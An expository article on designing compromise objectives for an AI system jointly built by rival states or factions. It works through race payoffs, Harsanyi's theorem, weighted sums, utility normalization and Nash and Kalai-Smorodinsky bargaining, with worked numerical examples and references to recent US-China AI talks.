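# Compromise objectives for AI systems that serve rival principals

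## Two rivals and one AI system

A compromise objective is a single goal for an AI system that serves two or more parties who want different things. The parties might be competing companies or adversarial states. They build one system together and have it pursue a mixture of their aims, instead of racing to build their own. The idea draws on bargaining theory and on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Much of its appeal is that rivals who will never agree on who should own a powerful system might still agree on what it should do. But it is hard to say whether agreeing on the system's goal can replace agreeing on who controls it.

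### The race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a very powerful AI system. If they race, both skimp on safety, and with probability 0.2 the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, A finishes first with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The winner gets all the technology's benefits, and the loser gets none. Getting all the benefits has a value of 1, and getting nothing has a value of 0.

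| How the race ends | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A wins | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| B wins | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0 | 1 |

On average, A gets 0.48 from racing and B gets 0.32. The two states together get 0.80, and they lose the other 0.20 to the risk of disaster.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the winner of a real technology race rarely takes everything. Some leaders do talk as if the winner of the AI race will. US President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

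Suppose that A and B build one system together. Neither is hurrying, so assume for now that there is no risk of disaster and they can divide the whole 1. The system puts a share *s* of its working capacity into A's projects and the rest into B's. A does better than in the race if *s* is above 0.48, and B does better if *s* is below 0.68, so both gain from any split between those limits. At *s* = 0.6, A gains 0.12 and B gains 0.08.

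Assuming that a joint project carries no risk is optimistic, but a deal can be better than racing even without that assumption. If the joint system had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the rivals would still have 0.90 to divide on average, compared with 0.80 if they raced.

### The terms of the bargain

A and B are the *principals*, meaning the people, companies or states that an AI system acts for. A system that acts for both is a *joint system*.

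A *utility function* ranks outcomes by giving each a number. A's utility function gives 1 to an A victory and 0 to both a B victory and a disaster. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, so A's expected utility from the race is 0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.48. A principal tries to maximize its expected utility.

The *disagreement point* is the pair of values the principals expect if they strike no bargain, here 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. The worse both sides think disaster would be, the lower these values are and the wider the range of splits both would accept. In the example, a state minds disaster only as much as losing, which is odd. If both states put disaster at −1 instead of 0, the disagreement point would drop to 0.28 for A and 0.12 for B, and both would accept any split that gives A between 0.28 and 0.88.

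A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Put 60% of capacity into A's projects" is a simple policy. "Put 60% into A's projects until there is a famine in B, then feed B first" is slightly more complex. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the standard formal version. At each step, the policy takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next. The principals choose the policy before the system starts, and each knows exactly what they have chosen. They can also choose a mixture, in which the system picks randomly between two policies, with odds set beforehand, and follows the one it picked to the end.

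A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. A joint system that left half its capacity idle and gave the two states 0.3 and 0.2 would fail this test, because using the idle half could help both. The 0.6 and 0.4 split passes. So does a split of 0.9 and 0.1, which B would refuse because it can expect 0.32 from racing. Pareto-optimality rules out waste but does not determine the split. To find a deal that both states would sign, one has to look for a Pareto-optimal policy that also gives each state more than the disagreement point.

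The *compromise objective* is the single goal, composed from A's and B's utility functions, that leads the joint system to follow such a policy.

### Where the gains come from

In the example, all the gain comes from avoiding disaster. Brian Tomasik's early essay on the subject, *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), relied entirely on a second source of gain. He imagined two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

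Both sides can do better than 50 by compromising, even though Tomasik's race carries no risk of disaster. The ecologists care more about the diversity of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists can offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything else. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this at about 60. This is possible because the two sets of values are not exact opposites, so each side can concede what matters less to it.

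Two real states would probably find gains of both kinds. If A cares most about its borders and B about its economic growth, a system that serves each state's main concern could give A 0.7 and B 0.6, each measured by that state's own values. Dividing a fixed pie of size 1 could not give them both that much.

Tomasik argues that the sides should split the gains roughly according to each side's chance of winning if the fight went on, which means 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. He admits that this is a rule of "might makes right" but sees no way around it, since a side that could expect more from fighting has no reason to settle for less. The Nash bargaining solution, the best-known formal rule, also starts from what each side would get without a deal. Tomasik adds that a weak movement that expects to grow should be wary of settling early, much as a startup's founders might hold out for a higher price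 instead of selling now.

The rule can fail when the sides disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a disaster-free race at 0.7, and B puts its own at 0.6. Then A expects 0.56 from racing and B expects 0.48. Together they want at least 1.04 out of a total of 1, so no split will satisfy both, even though both accept that racing carries a 20% risk of ruin. Tomasik suggests that such disagreement may be one reason animals and people fight more often than they should by this arithmetic, and adds that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength.

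### An indivisible prize

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight. War is costly, so there ought to be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, just as there is a range of splits that A and B both prefer to racing. Fearon gave most weight to two explanations: states have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it, and they cannot always trust each other to keep a deal. He also considered the possibility that the prize cannot be divided, as when two people claim the same throne.

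A powerful AI system could seem like something only one rival can own. Suppose the only possible deals are "A owns the system" and "B owns the system". B would reject the first because it gives B nothing, while B can expect 0.32 from racing. A would reject the second for the same reason, since A can expect 0.48 from racing. So they race, even though racing destroys a fifth of the value at stake.

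Fearon doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because states have ways to divide what looks indivisible. The side that gives up the prize can take compensation on some other issue, or the two can take turns or draw lots. A lottery that awarded the system to A with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both would prefer it to the race. But after the draw, the loser has to stand aside while its rival takes possession of a decisive technology. Robert Powell later replied to Fearon that this problem of commitment is the real obstacle, whatever the prize. Compensation can also fail because of sacred values. Tomasik points to research in which offers of money made people less willing to give way, while offers of some other sacred value were better received. A government that sees leadership in AI as a matter of national survival may well react to a cash offer the same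 way.

But an AI system, unlike a throne, has a goal of its own that its builders can specify. Possession may be impossible to split, since the chips sit in somebody's territory and somebody's soldiers guard the building, but the goal can be split in any proportion. A system in A's territory and under A's guard could still put 40% of its capacity into B's projects. B would then possess none of the system but receive 0.4, which is more than it could expect from the race.

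This works only if B cares about what the system brings about rather than about holding the system for its own sake. It also depends on how much each side values part of the prize compared with the whole. Tomasik describes an agent with increasing returns, for whom half of the resources is worth much less than half as much as all of them. If a share *s* were worth only *s*² to each state, A would need a share of at least 0.69 to match the race and B would need at least 0.57. These shares add up to 1.26, so no division would satisfy both. A mixture of the kind that Critch and Russell allow would still work. The system would draw once at the start, with a 0.6 chance for A and a 0.4 chance for B, and then pursue only the winner's goal. Tomasik thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare. Most parties satisfy their most important wants first and care less about each further gain, which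 makes compromise easier. If a share *s* were worth √*s*, A would accept anything above 0.23 and B anything above 0.10.

### Dividing the goal and dividing control

*Divided control* splits the power to run, change or stop a system between rivals, whatever the system pursues. For example, a data centre might work only while an officer from A and an officer from B both have their keys in the lock. Control would be divided even if the system inside worked for A alone. The system behind A's fences that devotes 40% of its capacity to B is the reverse case, because A alone controls it although its goal is divided. Rivals could also divide both the goal and the control.

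Each arrangement exposes B to a different danger. If the two states divide only the goal, B depends on A to leave the goal alone, so even a fair formula is worth very little to B if it does not trust A. Suppose B gives up its own programme in return for 0.4 of the joint system, and A later retrains the system with probability *p* to serve A alone, leaving B with nothing. B's expected utility from the deal is then 0.4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 0.32 it expects from racing if *p* is greater than 0.2. Even if A kept only its own 0.48 and gave B the entire gain from cooperation, B would get 0.52, and would still do better to race if it put the chance of betrayal above about 0.38.

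If B had its own key, it could shut down a system that A had tampered with, but this by itself would gain B nothing, because a stopped system produces nothing for either side. And if the two states have to turn their keys together for every important decision, they have to renegotiate each time and risk deadlock. A compromise objective is attractive because it settles the bargain once, in advance, including for situations that neither state has considered yet.

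The theory has mostly set this problem aside. In Critch and Russell's model, the principals choose a policy and the system then follows it. They leave cases in which the principals keep some active control after the system exists to future work, calling them "a separate technical challenge". Tomasik has a similar worry about what happens after the agreement. He suggests that rival factions could agree on a "compromise payload", a shared set of goals sent with every probe that colonises space, so that no faction could cheat by grabbing more than its share of territory. But he adds that a one-time compromise assumes the system's goals will stay the same as it learns and changes, which he thinks would be very difficult to achieve.

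### From theory to the US-China talks

Tomasik wrote about ideologies and drew lessons for conflict in general. Critch and Russell applied the idea to the design of AI systems, and to states in particular. They consider two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to cooperate on a very powerful and autonomous AI system. If the nations cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned system, both may prefer to build their own, which could start an arms race that leaves each less time to make its system safe. Critch wrote the paper mainly to start a research programme that would help avert such a race. The paper's theorem concerns principals with different beliefs, and its practical claim is that a joint system will appeal more to each of them if it takes those differences into account. The paper also gives smaller-scale examples, including office software that a whole team controls, household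 robots that answer to a family, and a web security system that several companies or nations share.

On the discussion forum LessWrong, Wei Dai and other contributors have explored a related idea in which the bargainers are themselves AI systems. Two systems with different utility functions could merge into one successor that maximises a combination of both functions. Merging might be easier for AI systems than for governments if the systems could inspect each other's code.

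Governments are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. The announced terms do not include a joint system. The Shenzhen understanding covers human control of each country's own military AI, but not what those systems should pursue.

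## Combining two utility functions into one

The simplest compromise objective is a weighted sum. If U_A and U_B are the two states' utility functions, the joint system maximizes the expected value of

w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B

The *weights* w_A and w_B are nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system would take 2 units from A only if doing so gave B more than 3.

The builders could add the two functions together, multiply them, or have the system help whichever state is doing worse. The usual argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

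### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered a group that has to rank lotteries, which are options with uncertain results but known odds. His theorem assumes that each member and the group as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto condition, under which the group is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. Any group that meets these conditions must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. These conditions alone allow a negative weight, which would make the group count a member's gain as a loss. Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition in a footnote that rules this out. Under it, the group finds one lottery at least as good as another if every member does, and strictly prefers it if at least one of those members also strictly prefers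 it.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum with an example about sharing fruit, and the argument works equally well for two states. Suppose the joint system does separate work for states A and B, and each state rates its worst result 0 and its best 1. The group has its own scale, on which it rates an outcome 0 if both states get their worst result and 1 if both get their best. Suppose it rates "best for A, worst for B" at 0.6 and the reverse at 0.4. How should it rate a plan that A rates at 0.7 and B at 0.6?

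A coin toss could decide the outcome in two ways. In a shared toss, heads means the plan goes ahead for both states, and tails means both get their worst result. In an either-or toss, heads means A gets its part of the plan while B gets its worst result, and tails means the opposite. Under both tosses, A has a 50% chance of a utility of 0.7, and B has a 50% chance of a utility of 0.6. Each state is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good for the group.

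A's rating of 0.7 means that A values the plan as much as a 70% chance of its best result. The group therefore values heads in the either-or toss at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and, by the same reasoning, tails at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The either-or toss is worth the average of the two, 0.33. The shared toss is worth the same amount, which is half the value of the plan, so the plan is worth 0.66. This equals the sum of the ratings 0.7 and 0.6, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

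Some philosophers reject the step that treats the two tosses as equally good. The shared toss always leaves the two states equally well off and the either-or toss never does, so a group that valued equality might prefer the shared toss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that such critics keep the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but drop it for lotteries. The objection has less force for rivals, since neither A nor B is signing the deal for the sake of equality. If both find two policies equally good, they have no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other.

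The assumption of shared beliefs is harder for rivals to meet. A and B have to agree on the odds of the coin and of everything the system's actions might lead to. According to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, several authors have found that the theorem cannot be extended to groups whose members hold different beliefs without giving up the Pareto condition.

### Gains from different priorities

Suppose A and B disagree about two issues. Getting its way on issue 1 is worth 8 to A, and getting its way on issue 2 is worth 2. For B the numbers are reversed.

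| Policy | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets its way on both issues | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B gets its way on both issues | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| They split each issue down the middle | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each gets its way on its main issue | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Both states would do better if the system maximized the equal-weight sum of their utilities than if it split every issue evenly, even though an even split looks fair. Maximizing the sum would give each state its main issue, and so a utility of 8 instead of 5.

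The whole gain comes from the difference in priorities. If B also valued issue 1 at 8 and issue 2 at 2, every division of the issues would total 10. The states could still gain by avoiding a dangerous race, but no division would beat an even split. Tomasik makes the same point about one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the paperclip faction has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight, it is indifferent between fighting and a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources, provided it values each additional unit equally. His deep ecologists and animal welfarists gain more from compromise because their priorities differ.

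Gains can also come from a quirk of technology. Tomasik imagines a staple design that has room for paperclips inside. The staple faction can then offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, leaving both sides better off. Having this extra thing to offer also shifts the balance of the bargain, which weights based only on each side's chance of winning a fight would not reflect.

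### Why every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem is about how a group should rank its options. Critch and Russell use a geometric version that applies directly to the choice of a policy. Each policy is a point on a graph with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. In the two-issue example, giving each state its main issue is the point (8, 8), and letting A have its way on both issues is (10, 0).

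The system can also toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies. A fair toss between (8, 8) and (10, 0) has an expected result of (9, 4), halfway along the line that joins them. The builders can reach any other point on the line by changing the odds. The attainable points therefore form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

If the set of achievable utilities had dents, some Pareto-optimal policies would not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose the only policies gave the two states utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the system could not toss coins. The compromise (4, 4) would be Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum would select it. With weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4, while one of the two extremes always scores at least 5. If the system can toss a fair coin between the extremes, each state gets an expected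 utility of 5, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

Let P be any Pareto-optimal point in an attainable region without dents. The points above and to the right of P would be better for both states, so none of them is attainable. A straight line through P can separate these points from the attainable region. The line cannot slope upward, because it would then pass through the points that are better for both, so its equation has the form w_A · x + w_B · y = c, where neither weight is negative. P lies on the line, so its weighted sum is c. Every other attainable point lies on the line or below it, so its sum is at most c, and P therefore maximizes the sum with those weights.

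The slope of the line is −w_A/w_B, so the ratio of the weights is the rate at which the system trades one state's utility for the other's at that point. At a sharp corner, lines with many different slopes fit. The point (8, 8) maximizes the weighted sum for any w_A from 0.2 to 0.8, so changing the weights within that range doesn't change what the system does.

For his ecologists and welfarists, Tomasik draws a *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-optimal combinations of utilities. It is a smooth curve on which each point has its own weights. If the welfarists get utility *u*, the ecologists get 100 − *u*²/100. Both sides get about 61.8 if the welfarists have a weight of about 0.55. With equal weights, the ecologists get 75 and the welfarists get 50, no more than the welfarists could expect from fighting.

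The reverse of the geometric result also holds if both weights are positive. A policy that maximizes the sum must then be Pareto-optimal, because helping one state without hurting the other would raise the sum. Critch and Russell's statement of the result also allows a weight of zero, in which case a policy that maximizes the sum may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, a system that gave B no weight could leave capacity unused once A had everything it wanted, even if that capacity could have helped B.

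This geometry holds even if A and B have different beliefs, since each can calculate its expected utility from its own probabilities. Shared beliefs matter when the builders want to give the system a single goal. If A and B agree on the probabilities, the weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expectation of one function, w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B, which the system can keep maximizing as it learns. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to change as observations come in.

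### Putting two utilities on one scale

Utility numbers have no natural unit. If we multiply all of A's numbers by 10, issue 1 is worth 80 to A and issue 2 is worth 20. A's preferences haven't changed, because it would still make the same choice between any two lotteries. But maximizing the equal-weight sum now gives A both issues, because 80 is more than B's 2 and 20 is more than B's 8. "Equal weights" therefore mean little until the two sides have agreed on their units.

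Adding a constant to all of A's utilities doesn't affect how the sum ranks policies, because it changes every policy's sum by the same amount. Only the choice of unit affects the ranking, and choosing a unit amounts to choosing a weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always build the weights into the scales and then simply add the utilities.

The most obvious remedy is *range normalization*, which sets each side's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. In the two-issue example, this undoes A's multiplication by 10, and each state gets its main issue again. But it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to both sides, and it requires an agreed list of options.

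The list of options can decide the outcome. Suppose B insists on including a catastrophe that neither state would choose, which A rates at −90 on its original scale and B rates at 0. A's range grows from 10 to 100, so the value of its main issue falls to 0.08 and that of its minor issue to 0.02. B's range is still 10, so its main issue is worth 0.8 and its minor issue 0.2. The system would now give both issues to B.

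Range normalization also favours a party that rates every option as either best or worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates this with moral theories, which pose the same mathematical problem as people. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that puts all lies at the bottom of its scale. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization treats the lie as being as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie must tell the truth.

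The paper tentatively favours *variance normalization*, which also accounts for the options between the extremes. Variance is the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean. The method divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that every party has the same variance. If one party rates half of all options at 0 and the other half at 1, while another rates most options near 0.5, the method divides the first party's utilities by a larger number.

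Calculating an average requires a weight for each option. The paper proposes using the probabilities that a decision-maker assigned to the options before learning anything. It acknowledges that comparisons between people then need one fixed set of probabilities, so A and B must share beliefs here too. In the catastrophe example, suppose the four ways of giving each issue entirely to one state are equally likely and the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Variance normalization then shrinks A's utilities by only about a fifth relative to B's, and each state still gets its main issue. If the probability were 1 in 10, B would get both issues again. The two states therefore couldn't agree on how to scale their utilities if they disagreed about the risk of catastrophe.

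The builders must also choose whether to normalize separately within each decision or once across all the decisions the system might face. If they normalize within each decision, a dispute over fishing quotas counts as much as one over missile defences. The system may also make circular choices, picking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The paper therefore favours normalizing once across all decisions, although it acknowledges that this is much harder in practice.

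Neither method guarantees a deal that both sides would accept. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists and welfarists both already use a scale from 0 to 100, but equal weights leave the welfarists no better off than a fight would. Rivals therefore have to set the weights by bargaining.

### When every split is equally good

A weighted sum can also fail to favor a compromise when the Pareto frontier is a straight line. Suppose A and B are dividing the joint system's capacity, with a share *s* worth *s* to A and the rest worth 1 − *s* to B. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 for every value of *s*, so the system would maximize its objective even if it gave everything to A or everything to B.

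Changing the weights does not help. If A's weight is 0.51, the best policy gives A everything, and B gets less than the 0.32 it could expect from racing. No pair of weights makes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B the only best split. Even if the states agreed on that split and chose weights that allow it, the objective would not favor it over other splits, and a rounding error or a small bias from training could decide who gets what.

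Flat frontiers are common in bargaining, because they arise whenever the parties can transfer something that both value at a constant rate, or only have to set the odds of a lottery. Diminishing returns remove the problem. If a share *s* is worth √*s* to each state, weights of about 0.55 on A's utility and 0.45 on the other state's give the weighted sum a single maximum, where A's share is 0.6.

In a LessWrong discussion of merging AI systems, one participant suggested bargaining over a probability distribution of weights. The system would draw its weights once and then keep them. A and B could agree on a 60% chance of weights that favour A and a 40% chance of weights that favour B. On the flat frontier, the draw would give everything to one state, but its expected value beforehand would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

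A distribution of weights that doesn't suit the frontier can waste the gains from compromise. In the two-issue example, a fair draw between giving A all the weight and giving B all the weight yields each an expected utility of only 5, although both could have had 8. Like any lottery between rivals, a draw also has the drawback that it relies on the loser to keep to the deal.

Another solution is to maximize a curved objective, such as the product of powers U_A^0.6 × U_B^0.4, where U_A and U_B are the two expected utilities. On the flat frontier, this product has a single maximum, which gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Changing units does not change the best policy, because multiplying A's utilities by 10 multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. But the best policy does depend on where each side sets its zero, which did not matter for the sum. With equal powers and each side's zero at the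 disagreement point, maximizing the product gives the Nash bargaining solution.

Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to rank lotteries by expected utility, but a system that maximizes a product of the two states' expected utilities does not rank them this way. Suppose it has to award one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whichever state gets it and 0 to the other, and the product gives both states equal exponents. Awarding the prize outright scores zero, because one state gets nothing. A fair coin toss scores higher, because it gives each state an expected 0.5. But if state A wins the toss and the system then reapplies its objective, handing over the prize scores zero, so the system prefers to toss again. The builders can avoid this by using the product only once, to choose a policy that the system then follows to the end.

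### Do AI systems have utility functions to add?

So far, A and B have each assigned a number to every outcome. A real government may be unable to say how many jobs it would give up for a slightly safer border. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends the theorem to parties that cannot rank every pair of options. Each party then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and the group has a set of ways to combine them. A joint system would still need a rule for choosing when those combinations rank the options differently.

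Adding utility functions might seem easier if the bargainers were AI systems. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared merging two AI systems with merging two companies. Companies that merge take on the lasting cost of making managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought AI systems could avoid this cost by handing everything they own to a successor with their combined goal, and that whole societies of them might voluntarily merge into one.

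Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where the comments turned to whether AI systems would have utility functions at all. One reader objected that even a system that behaved as if it were maximizing something might have its goal encoded in a neural network, in a form that nobody could write down. Dai replied that nobody would need to write it down, because two systems could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and optimize a weighted average of the outputs. He conceded that choosing the weights would probably mean looking inside those parts. If some systems had goals too entangled to separate, he expected them to lose out to rivals that could merge. Another participant worried that one of the two functions might be much easier to optimize than the other, so the merged system would neglect the harder one.

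Researchers have since looked for utility functions in language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, swapping the order to cancel out any bias toward the option listed first. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

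Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The larger the language model, the better this formula fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

This is decent evidence that large models have consistent stated preferences. It is much weaker evidence of what they would pursue over a long task, because the models only answered hypothetical questions with a single letter. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, still describes whether AI systems have values at all as a matter of debate. The fitted numbers also have no natural unit. Multiplying every average and every spread by 10 leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so anyone adding two models' utilities would first have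 to settle on a common scale, as A and B do.

States that want a compromise can supply the utility numbers themselves, without finding a utility function already inside a model. The builders then have to train the system to act on those numbers. But a common goal may not be enough for a merger if the two sides control their systems differently. Dai points out that a system whose human overseers can shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that has no such oversight, or a different kind. If A insists on being able to switch the joint system off and B refuses, no choice of weights will resolve the disagreement.

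## Setting the weights by bargaining

In the example, A and B both do better with a joint system than with a race if A's share is between 0.48 and 0.68. They still have to agree on one number in that range, and A wants a higher one than B does. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out which agreement two rational bargainers should reach. His solution also determines the weights in the compromise objective.

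### Nash's solution

Nash assumed that the bargainers know each other's preferences and are equally skilled, and he looked for a settlement that meets four conditions. It must be Pareto-optimal. If the possible deals look the same from both sides, both sides must gain equally. The units in which either side measures its utility can't affect the result. Finally, if some of the deals the bargainers would have passed over become impossible, they must still choose the same deal, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

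Only one rule meets all of these conditions. The bargainers must choose the deal that maximizes the product

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the expected utilities that A and B get from the deal, and d_A and d_B are the expected utilities they would get without one. The deal that this rule selects is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

Nash measures each side's gain from the disagreement point, in units that make the deal with the largest product of gains worth exactly 1 to each side. No possible deal can then offer total gains of more than 2, because a lottery that gave such a deal a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, the maximum. He then adds imaginary deals until the set forms a large square, symmetric between the two bargainers, with one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. In this larger set, the bargainers settle on (1, 1), the only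 Pareto-optimal deal that gives both the same gain. Removing the imaginary deals takes away only options that the bargainers passed over, so (1, 1) is also the settlement for the real set.

Suppose again that a share of the system's capacity is worth exactly its size to each state. The product is (*s* − 0.48) × (0.68 − *s*), which is largest halfway between the two limits, at *s* = 0.58. A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42, so each gains 0.10 compared with racing. Tomasik's proposal to split the gains according to the odds of winning would give A slightly more, 0.6.

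### From the product to the weights

Every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, so the Nash solution must come with weights of its own. Let g_A and g_B be the two states' gains at the solution. Consider a small change of policy that adds *a* to A's utility and takes *b* from B's. The product changes by about *a* × g_B − *b* × g_A. At the maximum no change can make this positive, so *a*/g_A is never larger than *b*/g_B. In other words, no small change can raise the weighted sum in which A's utility has a weight of 1/g_A and B's has a weight of 1/g_B. Because the set of attainable utilities has no dents, no large change can raise it either. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are

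w_A = g_B / (g_A + g_B) and w_B = g_A / (g_A + g_B)

The side that gains less from the deal gets the larger weight. In Nash's barter example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up everything except the box and gets everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's utility has 2.4 times the weight of Bill's. Each object goes to whoever values it more after weighting. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but Jack's 1 counts as 2.4, so Jack gets it. With equal weights, Bill would have kept it. The box is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Bill keeps it even with the unequal weights.

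The weights also adjust to any change of units. If A multiplies all its utilities by 10, its weight relative to B's falls to a tenth of what it was, so the system acts as before.

A side's weight can differ from its chance of winning a fight. In one version of Tomasik's dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the ecologists would win 80% of the time. On the frontier he uses, the product of the two sides' gains over fighting is largest when the ecologists get about 89 and the welfarists about 33. Those gains are 8.9 and 13.3, and the weights are inversely proportional to them, so the ecologists' weight is 0.6 and the welfarists' is 0.4, rather than 0.2. The welfarists' weaker position reduces what they get much more than it reduces their weight.

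The two states therefore have to solve the bargain before they know the weights. When a share is worth exactly its size, both weights are 0.5, and they don't determine the split because the frontier is straight. The builders would have to make the system's goal either the product itself or the 58–42 split.

### When more capacity matters less and less

Now suppose a share *s* is worth √*s* to each state. Winning everything is still worth 1 and losing is still worth 0, so the disagreement point stays at 0.48 and 0.32. The product is now largest when A's share is about 0.58, almost the same as before. But the states' utilities are about 0.76 and 0.65, and their gains of 0.28 and 0.33 are about three times as large as before, because a guaranteed half or so of the capacity is now much better than a gamble on all of it. The weights are about 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, and this time they are enough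 to determine the split.

B does much worse if it is the only one with diminishing returns, which make a party *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average. If A still values a share at its size, the Nash solution gives A about 0.71 of the capacity and B about 0.29, down from 0.42. B gets less partly because it would swap its 32% chance of winning everything in the race for a guaranteed share of just over 0.10, which weakens its bargaining position. Each extra bit of capacity also adds less to B's utility than the one before, so the product soon grows faster if the bit goes to A. This second effect doesn't depend on the race. If two parties would both get nothing without a deal, and only one has square-root utility, that party gets a third of the prize and the other gets two-thirds.

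Tomasik compares compromise by risk-averse parties to insurance, which benefits both sides even if only the customer minds risk. The deal still raises B's utility from 0.32 to 0.54. But B gives up a lot to avoid risk, and it has an obvious reason to hide how cautious it is.

### Rival rules

Nash's conditions are reasonable, but so are some others. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. In the square-root example, A could gain at most 0.47 and B at most 0.56, and each gets about 60% of its maximum. The *egalitarian solution* gives both sides the same gain, here 0.30. A purely utilitarian rule does not use the disagreement point and maximizes the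 sum of the two utilities with equal weights.

| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Weight on A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Egalitarian | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When the value of a share equals its size, the first three rules all give 0.58 and 0.42. The rules can give very different results when the two sides' prospects are less alike.

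The main complaint against Nash's rule is that one side can lose when the set of possible deals gets better. Suppose the joint system could offer A and B gains of (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or (0, 1), or any mixture of these. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). Engineers then improve the system so that (1, 0.7) is also possible. For any given gain to A, the most B can get is now at least as high as before. Yet Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.7), which lowers B's gain from 0.75 to 0.7, so B would have a reason to block the improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises both gains from 0.75 to about 0.77, so both sides would welcome it.

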